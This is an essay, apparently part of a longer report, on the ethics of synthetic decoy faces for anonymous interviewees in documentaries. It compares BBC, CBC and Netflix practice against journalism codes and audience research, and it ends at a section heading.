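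Some photojournalists prefer a stricter rule that bars synthetic images whatever the caption says. Hauge, a photojournalist quoted in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Photojournalists call for new ethical guidelines to address changing media landscape*, sees no place for AI images "in photojournalism at all". In 2023, World Press Photo, whose contest rules many photo agencies treat as a standard, considered accepting AI-generated images, but only in its "open format" category, which welcomes innovative techniques. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* reports that the organisers backed down after many photojournalists objected.

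A strict rule against alteration has advantages. Editors can apply it without guessing what viewers will believe, and an unaltered photograph does not become deceptive when someone copies it without the caption. But a newsroom that banned every alteration would have to stop blurring witnesses' faces and film them from behind or in shadow instead. If it allowed blurring and banned only synthetic decoys, it would need to explain how they differ.

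A blur only removes information from the picture, whereas a decoy replaces the witness's face with someone else's. The added face could mislead viewers, so a decoy needs a label and a blur doesn't.

### Can a label make a decoy acceptable?

Campbell (2014) notes in *Integrity of the Image* that a New York University committee proposed an icon in 1994, long before deepfakes, to help readers distinguish camera images from computer-generated ones. When a decoy face hides a witness's identity, the label has to keep viewers from mistaking it for the witness's real face, as a blur does without words.

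Whether it succeeds depends partly on how one reads the NPPA's phrase "can mislead". Taken literally, the phrase would rule out every decoy, because some viewer will always miss the caption. It would also rule out a lot of ordinary editing, since a viewer who doesn't know that producers shorten interviews might think the nurse spoke for four minutes without a pause. A more workable test is what a reasonable viewer would believe after seeing the picture with its label. This test allows a decoy whose caption stays on screen with the face, but not one disclosed only in the closing credits.

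The BBC's wording is more lenient in one respect. A producer who never considered that viewers might share clips without the caption would not "knowingly" mislead audiences, even though she should have foreseen it. The separate transparency requirement largely closes this gap, because it applies whatever she knew or intended.

The word "materially" also helps decide which errors count. It hardly matters if a viewer misremembers the caption and thinks the nurse has a long nose, but it does matter if a viewer wrongly thinks she was calm while describing a patient's death, because viewers use her manner to judge her account.

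The NPPA clause forbids alterations that mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects, so it covers mistakes about a subject's feelings as well as their identity. A caption can't make up for a weakened expression, so the producer has to compare the altered interview with the original and either correct the face or go back to blurring it. The clause also covers sound, so the label has to mention a changed voice, as the BBC's "AI-disguised face and voice" does.

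A caption can also make viewers too doubtful. The BBC notes in its case study that programmes often use this kind of disclosure to signal that something is artificial, such as a reconstruction in a crime documentary. A viewer used to those captions could think the BBC's wording means an actor is performing a script. The producer can prevent this by adding that the testimony is the witness's own. This goes a little further than the BBC's advice to explain how and why the programme used AI, but viewers of an interview most need to know whose words they are hearing.

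An explanation shouldn't be sufficient for every departure from the rules in the *Statement of Principles*, although the document might seem to make it so. An explanation helps only if it corrects the false belief. If the crew invented an accusation for the nurse, a true caption about her face or a small icon wouldn't correct it.

A labelled decoy that meets those conditions is consistent with the rules on misleading alteration. The producer also has to decide whether the witness should be anonymous. Under SPJ's 2014 rule, the nurse qualifies for anonymity if her managers would dismiss her and no one else can supply the information, but an official who prefers not to answer for his decisions does not qualify.

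Decoys could make producers less careful about granting anonymity. A blur hides the main witness's expressions, which gives the producer a reason to ask whether she would speak openly. A convincing decoy removes much of that drawback. In its case study, the BBC says easy anonymity could protect interviewees "who should be pressed harder to speak in public". A rule that limits anonymity to people in danger therefore matters more when the disguise is convincing. During the discussion of the SPJ revision, a participant named Walsh suggested adding examples of good disclosures about anonymous sources. An example for decoys could include both the reason for hiding the witness and what the programme changed.

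### Deceiving a suspect to inform the public

Codes sometimes permit journalists to deceive people. SPJ's 2014 code discourages undercover and other secret methods of gathering information unless open methods will not produce information vital to the public. A reporter who takes a job in a care home to film abuse could meet both conditions, because the public needs to know about the abuse and the managers would be unlikely to commit it in front of a camera crew.

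This exception concerns how reporters gather information, so it does not extend to an unlabelled decoy, even when the story is important and the source is in danger. The care-home reporter deceives the managers so that viewers can learn the truth. If she then misled the viewers, she would undermine the purpose that justified deceiving the managers.

An undercover reporter could be justified in using a synthetic face to deceive the person she is investigating, but not her viewers. Suppose she has to question a people smuggler over a video call, but he knows her face, so she covers it with a synthetic one and poses as a customer. If she had no open way to get vital information, the exception for undercover reporting could justify fooling him. But when her programme shows the call, she has to tell viewers that the face is false.

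Even if the exception did cover audiences, an unlabelled decoy would rarely meet the necessity condition. The BBC says that disclosure added no cost to its film about Alcoholics Anonymous and did not significantly lengthen production. If a label would endanger a source, the producer could leave out the picture and have a reporter summarise what the source said. Viewers would not see the source speak, but they would know they were relying on the reporter's word.

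The case is harder when the person a filmmaker wants to mislead is watching the film. David France changed the views through some windows in *Welcome to Chechnya* to confuse pursuers, so every other viewer saw the false views too. Unlike an undercover reporter, a filmmaker who puts a false clue in the picture can't choose whom to deceive, so the exception for undercover reporting doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the disclosure.

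### Where working journalists draw the line

The codes show what professional bodies have agreed on, but journalists also have views about cases that no rule covers. *Deepfakes and Journalism* (Raemy, Bendahan Bitton and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 journalists at major media organisations in Germany and Switzerland, held between September 2022 and May 2023. The German participants were mainly reporters who had covered deepfakes, plus people recommended by other participants. In Switzerland, the researchers asked the nine largest news outlets to put forward representatives. They interviewed each participant for 60 to 70 minutes and sorted the transcripts by theme.

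The interviews show which arguments journalists make, but not how common each view is in the profession. Raemy and colleagues acknowledge that letting outlets choose their own representatives may have biased the Swiss group. Participants also varied a lot in how much they knew about the technology, and they spoke before synthetic video became as cheap and convincing as it is now.

From these conversations, Raemy and colleagues separate three uses of deepfakes in journalism:

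- Altering the presentation means changing how journalists deliver verified news, for example with a synthetic newsreader or an automatic translation. Raemy and colleagues consider this the use most compatible with journalism.
- Altering the content means adding to or changing a report about something real. Examples include depicting a historical event that no one filmed, or hiding an endangered person in a documentary. They find this much less compatible, and acceptable only with a clear connection to a real event.
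- Altering the subject or the event itself means showing something that didn't happen, such as the leaders of two warring countries negotiating peacefully. They find this incompatible with journalism even when the maker bases it on available data.

A labelled decoy face alters the content but keeps the connection to a real event, because the interview took place. An invented sentence alters the event, because the nurse never said it. The scheme therefore handles both cases correctly. However, the researchers used their own judgment to decide where anonymity belongs in the scheme, and they quote no interview passage about a disguised witness.

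The categories work less well as a test of deception. The Swiss newspaper *Blick* and the German news site ntv.de have used synthetic versions of presenters' voices to read out articles. This changes only the presentation, but without a disclosure listeners would wrongly believe that the presenter had read the article. Viewers of a video showing an imaginary peace negotiation may not form any false belief about what happened if a prominent caption stays on screen throughout. Raemy and colleagues reject such a video because they think journalism should report reality. That is a reasonable view of what journalism is for, but it does not show that the video is deceptive.

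Several participants had doubts about labels even for material based on facts. One said a labelled deepfake would still show what "could have been" and not the truth. Another argued that journalists who invent an image create something false even if they can prove the event happened that way. This objection is strong against a realistic reconstruction, where the journalist had to make up details in the image. It is weaker against a decoy face, because the woman underneath did say those words to a camera, and the caption tells viewers to disregard the only invented details.

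The journalists also worried that labels on some videos would make people suspicious of all the others. Labelling decoys is supposed to do the opposite, by letting viewers trust footage without a label. This works only if broadcasters label consistently and viewers know they do. The journalists had little reason to assume either, given how much unlabelled synthetic material people see outside the news.

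The name of the technology affected participants' answers too. They found it easier to consider benefits when the conversation was about "synthetic media" or AI, and some saw no use at all for "deepfakes" in journalism. One said that, as a journalist, they would not discuss uses for deepfakes because that would be like discussing uses for deception. Part of the opposition in these interviews may therefore be to the fakery that the word "deepfake" suggests, rather than to every use of the software.

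One participant suggested that a deepfake video needs a much greater public interest to justify it because it deceives people more. This is the reasoning behind undercover reporting, and it doesn't work when the people being deceived are the audience. A greater public interest in a subject gives viewers a stronger claim to accurate information about it, so it can't also be a reason to mislead them.

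Another participant asked whether investigative reporters who have plenty of off-the-record information but no quotes or pictures should create a deepfake. Suppose a source has described a secret meeting to them in detail. A realistic video of it would look like independent evidence, although everything in it came from the source and the software. The reporters can instead tell viewers what the source described and why they believe it. If they also want a picture, a drawing would illustrate the account without looking like a recording.

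## Why did the BBC use synthetic faces when CBC News refused to?

The BBC and CBC News, the English-language news service of Canada's public broadcaster, are among the few broadcasters that have explained in public why they did or didn't give a contributor a synthetic face. They did so in case studies for Partnership on AI. Both had people who would talk about something painful only if no one could recognise them, and both meant to tell viewers about any synthetic face, but the BBC went ahead while CBC News refused.

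### Three recovering alcoholics and a teacher

*I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery* aired on BBC2 on 7 December 2022. The production company Daisybeck Studios had permission to film inside meetings of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), which no crew had done before, and to interview three members. By tradition, AA members don't disclose their identity outside meetings, so the graphics company Glassworks replaced the three members' faces with synthetic ones.

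In its case study for Partnership on AI, the BBC says the crew got the interviewees' consent to the face swap before filming. At the start of the programme, the narrator says that "deepfake technology" has changed the faces of all the recovering alcoholics interviewed, and explains why. The caption "Faces have been digitally altered" appears whenever one of them is on screen. One interviewee also explains the disguise to viewers, adding that "it doesn't matter that it's not my face".

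The method limited when and how the crew could film the interviews. Broadcast reports that they had to film all three, along with the replacement faces, on a single day under identical conditions. They also had to film early, whereas documentary makers usually leave their main interviews until they know what to ask.

CBC recounts in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI to conceal a news source's identity* that a local news team was preparing a video report on online romance fraud. One victim was a teacher in his early fifties who had lost tens of thousands of dollars and hadn't told his family or friends. CBC's Journalistic Standards and Practices require reporters to give a source's full name except in rare cases where the source's safety or livelihood might be at risk. CBC decided that the teacher qualified for this exception.

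Normally CBC would have blurred the teacher's face and sped up or slowed down his voice. The producers instead found software that would replace him with a virtual man of similar age and features, who would have a different voice but show the teacher's own emotions. CBC's standards office, which has the final say on journalistic practices, rejected the idea in what CBC describes as a "quick and easy" decision.

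### Is a blur neutral?

The BBC argues against blurring partly because it hides emotion. Daisy Scalchi, who commissioned the film, thought the synthetic faces brought out the feeling in the interviewees' testimony. CBC agreed that this was an advantage, listing the source's tone and original emotions among the "truth-upholding" benefits of a virtual persona.

The BBC also thought a blur could make the interviewees look guilty. Its case study says the usual ways of hiding a face can suggest "perpetrator" to some viewers, and the executive producer, Pamela Gordon, told Broadcast that blurring implies the person might have done something wrong. That would be unfair to people who had agreed to speak up for recovery, or to a fraud victim who was hiding what had happened from his family.

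CBC prefers blurring because audiences understand it well. But a viewer who knows why a face is blurred can still find the person slightly suspect, a risk that CBC's list of pros and cons leaves out. CBC's usual voice disguise also has a drawback, because it slows a man's speech, and pace is one of the things listeners use to judge whether he is hesitant or upset.

CBC said it could not accept "even a small possibility of misleading the audience", but its traditional disguises carry that risk too. A fairer comparison would cover which mistakes each disguise causes, how serious they are and how many viewers make them. The BBC can't make that comparison any better than CBC can, because its claim about blurring is based on its producers' judgment.

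The BBC and Daisybeck also rejected using actors, who would have distanced viewers from the people telling the stories.

### Would viewers understand the label?

CBC expected some viewers to misread the picture however it was labelled, because too few people understood the technology. Its strongest argument is that viewers who tune in halfway through, or see a clip with the caption cropped out, still know that a blurred face is a disguise but would probably mistake a convincing synthetic face for a real one.

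The BBC dealt with this by repeating the disclosure in speech and in writing. But the caption was vague. A viewer who had missed the narrator could take "digitally altered" to mean a little retouching, and conclude that the real woman looked more or less like the face on screen.

Gordon told Broadcast that she wanted something viewers "would know was deepfake but would ignore", so that they could focus on the words and emotions of the testimony. Viewers might do that, but they might also forget that the features were borrowed and judge the speaker by them, as CBC feared.

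Neither broadcaster knew how often synthetic faces would mislead viewers. The BBC hadn't studied what audiences thought of the swapped faces or whether they understood the disclosures, and reports only that the disclosure "was felt to be enough". CBC acknowledged that it had no data.

Lacking evidence, CBC chose to wait until the public knew more about synthetic media. But people learn a visual convention mainly by seeing it used, so if every honest broadcaster waits, viewers will learn about synthetic faces mostly from fraudsters. The BBC saw the exposure its film gave the technology as a benefit. A full-length documentary with time for a spoken explanation is also a better place to introduce the method than a local news item, so each broadcaster's choice suited its programme.

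### Does a decoy face make a false claim?

CBC also objected that using the persona would have meant showing an image that was "not accurate by any reasonable definition". This objection would apply even if every viewer read the label. On this view, the persona differs from a blur because it misrepresents the teacher's face instead of only hiding it.

CBC's standards don't treat every inaccurate image that way. Producers may re-enact an event if they keep to the facts, using sources such as transcripts and official documents, and if viewers can clearly identify the re-enacted scenes. They may also use a "simulated scene" that only gives an impression of what happened, as long as the presentation makes that clear. An actor in such a scene doesn't look like the real person, but CBC isn't claiming that he does. By the same reasoning, CBC could have shown the virtual man without claiming that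 the teacher looked like him, because it would have told viewers that the teacher didn't.

CBC could reply that viewers already know how to watch a re-enactment, while a decoy appears in an interview, where they expect to see the person who is speaking. That distinction is fair, but the objection then depends on whether viewers understand the label, and it doesn't show that a labelled decoy is false in itself.

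According to a note in the case study, some details were changed for privacy and business reasons, so the victim may not be a teacher or in his fifties. CBC did nothing wrong, since it disclosed the change and was writing for people interested in policy. But it protected the man much as a labelled decoy would have, by pairing false details with a disclosure. A good caption would be more informative than the note, because viewers would know which detail to disregard.

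CBC's argument about impressions is stronger. It rarely uses pseudonyms, because names, faces and voices all affect how an audience perceives someone, partly without the audience noticing. Readers told that "Agnes" is not a woman's real name may still picture someone older than if the reporter had chosen "Chloe". A face probably has a much stronger effect. Viewers might have decided that the teacher was an easy target if the software had made him look timid, or wondered why he needed to look for love online if it had made him handsome. A caption saying the face was synthetic might not correct either impression, because viewers might not realise that the face had caused it.

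The teacher's real face would also have prompted snap judgments that might have been just as wrong. A decoy often replaces one unreliable impression with another. But the broadcaster chooses the decoy, so it is responsible for any bias it could have foreseen. A real face can also be good evidence. Years of heavy drinking may show in someone's skin, and a decoy with a healthy complexion could suggest that the drinking did little harm.

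A labelled decoy hides a person's features without making a false claim about them, but it can still give viewers false beliefs about her character or health. Producers could check for this before broadcast by showing the disguised interview to a few people, asking them to describe the speaker, and comparing their answers with what the crew knows about her.

### Lookalikes and leaks

CBC worried that the virtual man might happen to look like a real one, who could then seem to have confessed on television to losing his savings in a romance scam. The BBC also raised the possibility of a lookalike. A decoy made from a volunteer's face will certainly resemble a real person, but the volunteer can agree to that in advance. Her consent needs to cover the chance that an acquaintance will miss the caption and think she is an alcoholic.

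A decoy can also resemble the person it is meant to hide. This one would have had features comparable to the teacher's. CBC, which didn't know how much randomness the software introduced, asked whether some combination of artificial features might identify him. Making the decoy less like him would have reduced that risk but given viewers a less accurate impression of him.

CBC also couldn't find out how the software company used private data. In its standards, CBC promises not to reveal any details that could identify a source it has agreed to protect. Anyone who obtained the original video from the company could have used it to identify this man. CBC admitted that no one was likely to try, but it expected the danger to be greater in more controversial stories.

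This was a good reason to reject that company's software, but not to reject decoy faces in general, because a broadcaster can make them on its own computers, as the BBC later did. The BBC also relied on an outside company, Glassworks, for the AA film. But Glassworks worked with the crew at every stage of production, so the crew was better placed to ask what happened to the footage.

### What the BBC was unsure about

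The BBC ends its case study with several doubts about its method. It had assumed that face swapping was a less intrusive way to make someone anonymous, but says this assumption needs research. It also points out that people respond to attractiveness, so a generated face might change how they feel about an interviewee and her story.

It also asked whether a producer may change someone's race. Suppose a Black man says that a bank refused him a loan it gave to white customers, and the producer gives him a white volunteer's face. Viewers would lose a fact that the testimony depends on, and a caption saying that his face was disguised wouldn't tell them his race. The decoy should keep the contributor's race when it bears on the story, and keeping it is safer even when it doesn't, since viewers will probably assume that the decoy matches. The exception is when the contributor lives in a place so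 small that his race would identify him. The producer could then state that the disguise may not reflect his ethnicity, which would reveal little about him.

The film's makers also feared that decoys would become routine. Gordon told Broadcast that the method could offer "an easy way out" to filmmakers whose subjects have difficult stories, and that she would hate it to become the default. Scalchi wanted any future use to have "a real purpose". The BBC's case study also raises the concern that producers would stop pressing people to appear openly.

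CBC's procedure offers some protection against this, because it decided whether the teacher should be anonymous separately from how to disguise him. Even so, it granted him anonymity under a rule about safety and livelihood, when his known reason was that his family and friends hadn't heard about the fraud. He may have had other reasons that CBC kept private. If not, CBC read its rule generously at a time when it used only traditional disguises, so a newsroom can grant anonymity easily even without decoys.

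### Why the shared framework allowed both decisions

Both broadcasters supported the same voluntary guidance, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023). It has separate recommendations for people who build synthetic media tools, people who create the media and people who distribute it. It recommends that creators disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how people perceive the material, and explain how they obtained informed consent from the people in it. It also recommends that publishers label any unattributed synthetic media they distribute clearly enough that "no reasonable viewer" could mistake it for real.

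The BBC says it followed the disclosure principle while making the film. The BBC must have worked from a draft, because the film aired almost three months before Partnership on AI published the final text on 27 February 2023.

The framework didn't settle the question because it mainly covers how to use synthetic media responsibly, and CBC's question was whether to use them at all. It lists "creating realistic fake personas" among the techniques that people can use either responsibly or to cause harm. A broadcaster can follow its guidance for creators either by disclosing a decoy and getting consent or by never making one. In its summaries of the two cases, Partnership on AI could therefore credit the framework with helping the BBC disclose its swaps and with supporting the standards under which CBC refused.

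The broadcasters also interpreted parts of the framework differently. An appendix lists harms to avoid, such as fraud, extortion and disinformation about an individual. The BBC found none of them relevant to its film, but CBC thought its persona might come close to disinformation, which would harm the accuracy of the story and therefore the audience. The framework sets no limit on how many viewers may misunderstand a label before it counts as a failure. It also doesn't cover impressions that persist despite a label, and CBC asked for guidance on these in future versions.

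Partnership on AI doesn't audit or certify anyone, and it describes the document as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". It does require supporters to publish case studies, which other organisations can use somewhat like case law. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, compared the first eleven case studies for Partnership on AI. They noted that CBC decided against synthetic faces partly because the public didn't yet understand synthetic media, and that the BBC did not consider this a concern. They called CBC's reluctance understandable but didn't rule on which broadcaster was right. Their proposed revisions included using more than one kind of disclosure, which the BBC had already done.

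Later recommendations, in Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), are closer to CBC's view of the problem. Partnership on AI warns that disclosures will fail if people don't understand them, and calls for regular research on how different audiences interpret them. It also praises the soft halo around the disguised faces in *Welcome to Chechnya*. The halo at least partly answers CBC's best objection, because no one can crop it out like a caption.

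### Have the rules changed?

After the romance-fraud case, CBC News turned its decision into a general rule. In June 2023, its editor-in-chief, Brodie Fenlon, published guidance saying that CBC will not use AI to generate a voice or a new likeness for a confidential source. It will keep to voice modulation, blurring and silhouettes. Some of CBC's reasons would not apply to a volunteer's face that it added on its own computers, but the rule would exclude that too. CBC nevertheless said in its case study that it was open to exploring generative AI to protect sources.

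Fenlon published new guidelines on 25 November 2025. They promise that the public will never have to question whether something CBC produced is real or AI-generated, according to World Press Freedom Canada's *Media Leaders Convene Canadian AI Journalism Alliance* (2025). Patterson and Tailleur's *AI in Canadian newsrooms* reports that CBC requires full disclosure and advance approval from its standards office for any AI-generated content, and has strict policies against generating images or video.

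It is unclear whether the new guidelines repeat the ban on synthetic likenesses for confidential sources, and a rule about advance approval could allow an exception. But CBC doesn't seem to want one. Its chief of staff, Kenny Yum, wrote in *Truth and Trust* in March 2026 that using generative AI to make any text, audio or video for the public "poses a great risk to public trust", and he made no exception for protecting sources.

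The BBC still allows decoy faces. IBC reports that when the BBC updated its AI guidance, its director of nations, Rhodri Talfan Davies, cited face swapping to anonymise contributors as an example of AI use that the BBC will label.

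## How do viewers respond to interviewees with synthetic faces?

The BBC and CBC made different choices without knowing how viewers would respond to a decoy face. A general audience saw decoy faces in *The Investigation of Lucy Letby*, directed by Dominic Sivyer, which Netflix released on 4 February 2026. Letby is a former neonatal nurse serving 15 whole-life sentences for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at a hospital in Chester, England. Two of the film's contributors appear in disguise. "Sarah" is the mother of a baby the film calls Zoe, and "Maisie" is a university friend of Letby's who believes she is innocent. The film also includes interviews with people who doubt the convictions, so viewers have good reason to study both women's faces.

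### What Netflix told viewers

The Netflix documentary about Lucy Letby opens with a notice, quoted in Frew's *Lucy Letby Netflix documentary slammed for 'AI' interview with victim's mum*: "Some contributors have been digitally disguised to maintain anonymity." It adds, "Their names, appearances, and voices have been altered." PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* shows the caption "Digitally Anonymised", which appears in the top right corner when either disguised woman is on screen.

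Neither the notice nor the caption mentions AI, and Frew found no reference to it in the credits. Netflix acknowledged its use on its website, where Mallikarjuna (2026), in *Who Is Lucy Letby?*, calls the disguise "a creative decision by the filmmakers", made with both women's consent, to keep them anonymous "either by request or due to court order". A court order would explain why the filmmakers had to hide someone, but not why they gave her a new face instead of blurring her own.

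Netflix didn't explain how the disguise worked, and the press disagreed. According to PetaPixel, Esquire reported that AI had generated both women entirely, while People described an overlay, like a filter on the video. The disguised women cry at some points in the film. The tears could be their own if the disguise was an overlay, but if software generated the whole figure, viewers can't know where the tears came from.

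The filmmakers also put Maisie's decoy face into old photographs of her with Letby (Burke, 2026, *Viewers are finding witnesses in Lucy Letby Netflix documentary deeply 'unsettling'*). A viewer who understood the notice can work out that the photographs must be altered too. But documentaries usually show old photographs as evidence of the past. Blurring Maisie's face would have hidden her identity without creating a new image of the friendship.

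### What viewers objected to

Many of the complaints journalists quoted were about how the women looked and moved. A Reddit user quoted by PetaPixel saw facial expressions that "didn't match the tone of what was being said" and a "robotic dead look in the eyes". Another viewer, quoted in Hello!'s *Netflix viewers slam 'creepy' and 'distracting' detail in new true-crime documentary*, compared one of the figures to a silicone robot whose face was out of sync with its speech. These faults are plausible, since laboratory studies have found that face swaps reproduce eyes and negative emotions poorly.

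Other people thought the disguise was disrespectful. GB News' *Lucy Letby Netflix doc sparks criticism for 'disturbing' method to anonymise witnesses* quotes one person's complaint that the film looked "cheap and fake" even though its victims were real.

 

Another viewer, quoted by Burke, called the disguise "a huge injustice to the actual mother". Several viewers would have preferred a blur, a silhouette or an actor. Professional critics were divided. Frew reports that The Standard called the disguises a "morally egregious use of AI slop". The critic in CinemaBlend's *Netflix's New True Crime Doc Uses AI* usually dislikes AI in films but accepted the disguises, comparing them to the shadows and voice modulators of older crime programmes. He gave the filmmakers credit for disclosing the change at the start and whenever the women appeared.

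Complaints on social media are not a representative sample of viewers, so they don't establish that the reaction was "near-unanimous", as Frew calls it. People who didn't mind the faces had little reason to post about them, and journalists writing about a backlash look for angry posts. Frew's and Burke's articles both include the same remark about "grotesque" photographs. The comments also mix several objections. Someone who writes "AI slop" may dislike these particular faces, or any use of AI in a film about dead children. The posts are useful for identifying what can go wrong with a decoy, but not for estimating how many viewers it bothered.

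### Comparing a face swap with a blur

Researchers have to show people the same footage in different versions to separate the effect of a disguise from the effect of the story. For *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos*, Wöhler, Ikehata and Aizawa (2024) recorded 16 half-minute scenes in shopping districts, parks and tourist spots. They used a 360-degree camera, which records in every direction and so also films passers-by who haven't agreed to appear. They then made three disguised versions of each scene, one with black boxes, one with blurring and one with face swaps. The swaps gave every passer-by the same synthetic face.

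Twenty people in the United States watched on ordinary screens, and another 20 at the researchers' university in Japan wore headsets. Each person saw all 16 scenes without sound, four of them unaltered and four with each disguise. After each scene, participants said whether they thought the faces were disguised and, if so, how. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version | Ordinary screen | Headset |
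|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Blur | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Face swap | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| Unaltered | 58.7% | 87.5% |

Participants had seen an example of each technique beforehand, so they knew to look for face swaps. Even so, eight of the screen viewers and four of the headset viewers never correctly identified one. Screen viewers also often suspected that unaltered faces were disguised.

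Participants did not prefer the face swaps overall, even though they hadn't noticed them. The screen group rated face-swapping the most pleasant disguise but had no clear preference between it and blurring. The headset group preferred blurring. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 20 headset viewers recommended blurring for this kind of video, six recommended face-swapping and two would have accepted either.

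In interviews, participants often called the swapped faces natural, but some found them unsettling, especially when a face flickered or didn't fit properly. Three said blurring was familiar from television. Six had trouble judging whether the swaps protected anyone, because they couldn't tell which faces had been swapped. These responses give some support to CBC's preference for a disguise that audiences already understand.

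Interview viewers see one face in close-up for minutes, so they have more chance to notice flaws, and they use the face to judge what the person is saying. The passers-by in Wöhler and colleagues' study, by contrast, said nothing, and no caption disclosed the swaps. The study also measured how well people thought each disguise worked, not whether anyone could recognise the passers-by. It is good evidence that people can miss an unlabelled swap even when they are looking for one, but it provides little evidence about labelled interviews. The study is also early, and its software struggled with profiles and partly hidden faces. Better software would probably cause less discomfort and make unlabelled swaps even harder to notice.

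An older study compared ways of replacing a face, but didn't compare them with blurring. In *Examining StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method*, Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh (2022) asked people to judge photographs altered by five AI methods. Three of the methods mixed a real face with an invented one in different proportions. The mixture that kept the most of the real face preserved some of its attributes better, but participants also found the person easier to identify than with one of the rival methods. Across all five methods, participants thought naturalness was preserved worst. That result describes 2022 software, so a producer choosing a tool now shouldn't rely on it.

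The closest result on empathy involves a different disguise. Wöhler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants watched interviews with common disguises and interviews that AI had redrawn in an artistic style. They then answered questions about their concern for the speaker and their ability to see the speaker's perspective. Responses to the two kinds of interview were similar, and both differed from responses to the unaltered videos. If decoy faces had the same effect, producers would lose their main reason for using them. But a decoy is supposed to keep details of expression that a stylised picture may lose, so the result may not apply to decoys.

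None of these experiments compared a labelled decoy with a blur for trust, empathy or suspicion of guilt. The Dartmouth test of *Welcome to Chechnya* didn't include a blur either, so none of this evidence bears on the BBC's claim that blurring suggests guilt. A useful experiment would show separate groups the same interview with the speaker's face bare, blurred or replaced by a labelled decoy. It would ask participants how they felt about the speaker and whose face, voice and expressions they thought they had seen and heard.

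### What an AI label changes

The label on a decoy might also affect viewers. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tested this with still portraits. First, 169 people online rated how AI-made a set of synthetic faces looked, so that the researchers could select faces people reliably recognised as AI. Then 30 people in a laboratory looked at 240 portraits, half synthetic and half photographs of real people, for four seconds each. Some portraits were labelled "Made with AI" in the bottom right corner, some were labelled "Made by a human", and some had no label. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

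The researchers tracked participants' eyes and recorded electrical activity from their scalps (electroencephalography, or EEG). The clearest effects were on eye movements. When a synthetic face had a label, participants' eyes paused on the picture about 4% more often, and the pauses were about 5% shorter. Labels also shortened the pauses on real faces but barely changed their number. Participants seem to have divided their attention differently without spending clearly more time on the picture overall.

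The EEG results were weaker. Labelled faces tended to produce a larger early response, which is associated with attention. Wrongly labelled faces also tended to produce a larger later response, which is associated with re-evaluating what one sees. But the 95% intervals for both effects include zero, so the labels may have had no effect on either response. A third response, associated with emotional engagement, showed no clear change.

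This differs from the earlier finding by Eiserbeck and colleagues that smiles affected people less when they believed the faces were fake. Mitrevska and colleagues think the smiles explain the difference, because they added emotion to the pictures. They also point out that in the earlier experiment, believing a face was fake didn't change responses to angry expressions. Documentary makers would benefit if the same were true of grief, but neither experiment shows that it is.

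Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the face itself gives viewers little sign of whether it is synthetic. Their evidence is weak, because they selected synthetic faces that people could recognise, and similar EEG responses don't prove that participants couldn't tell the difference. The synthetic and real portraits also came from collections with different backgrounds and lighting.

 The photographs had white backgrounds and grey clothing, while the synthetic portraits tended to have pastel backgrounds and smoothed skin.

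The study didn't measure trust, and its label differs in meaning from a documentary caption. "Made with AI" suggests that the picture shows no real person, whereas a decoy covers a real person's face. The surrounding material may also matter. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2019), which Mitrevska and colleagues also describe, participants read Airbnb profiles written by people, but the researchers presented some as the work of AI. Participants trusted these profiles less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Viewers might make a similar comparison in a documentary that mixes unaltered faces with decoys, although a disguised witness's words are still her own.

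### Which uses of AI do audiences accept?

The BBC's *Embedding the Audience* (2024) covers AI in programmes more generally. It reports on 15 workshops that the research company Ipsos held in November 2023 with 150 people in Britain, the United States and Australia. Of the uses of AI in video, participants were least comfortable with lifelike AI actors, presenters and newscasters, which they said could make them feel tricked. They had mixed views on audio re-enactments of crimes and historical events, and were particularly uneasy about recreating people without their consent. They also didn't want AI to edit news footage or recreate pictures of real events.

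Ipsos repeated the research in 2025 with a survey of 2,000 British adults and six online workshops. The BBC's *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that 58% of those surveyed had used generative AI, and the same share felt nervous about its use in media and entertainment. Workshop participants had become more comfortable with AI special effects but less so with AI images in news. Ipsos sums up that people accept AI that helps behind the scenes but resist AI that replaces human creativity, voice or editorial judgment.

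The reports discuss invented presenters and replaced actors, but not real interviewees disguised with synthetic faces. Like the use that people accepted least, a decoy puts a lifelike synthetic person on screen, but its purpose is to let a real person speak. Viewers who don't realise this may object to it as they would to an AI newscaster. People in the 2025 research also wanted to know why a programme had used AI and who was responsible for the result. Netflix's opening notice explains that the contributors needed anonymity, but the statement that they agreed to the method is on its website, where many viewers won't see it.

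### Do viewers dislike decoys, or do decoys mislead them?

Viewers can dislike a decoy because they know it is one. The person who compared a contributor to a silicone robot clearly didn't think the face was real. Participants in the 360-degree study found scenes less distracting and more realistic when they didn't notice that the faces had been disguised. Better software could therefore make viewers more comfortable but also make unlabelled decoys more deceptive. If producers make decoys more convincing in response to complaints, they will depend more on captions to tell viewers that the faces are synthetic.

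Some viewers strongly disliked the synthetic faces in the Letby film, but nobody knows what share of the audience they represent. Producers should still take the complaints seriously, because a viewer who is distracted by a mother's face may not listen to her testimony. A disguise that draws ridicule could also hurt the person it protects. These are reasons to use a better decoy or go back to a blur, but they don't show that the film was dishonest.

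There is less evidence on whether the film misled viewers. The critics and many of the people who complained knew they weren't seeing the women's real faces, so the repeated caption seems to have worked for them. But it was less clear what remained real. The CinemaBlend critic had first expected the opening notice to mean blurred or darkened faces. Frew couldn't tell whether the filmmakers had altered the women's faces and voices or animated them entirely. The Daily Dot told its readers that the contributors were "seemingly just replaced by AI".

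Some viewers may dismiss real testimony as a performance by software, while others may assume that every expression is Sarah's own, which might also be wrong. The label "Digitally Anonymised" corrects neither mistake. If the filmmakers used an overlay, they could have added that the contributors' words and expressions were their own. If software produced the expressions, they needed to say so, because viewers would then have no basis for judging either woman's sincerity by her face.

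## Does a label undo the impression a fake video leaves?

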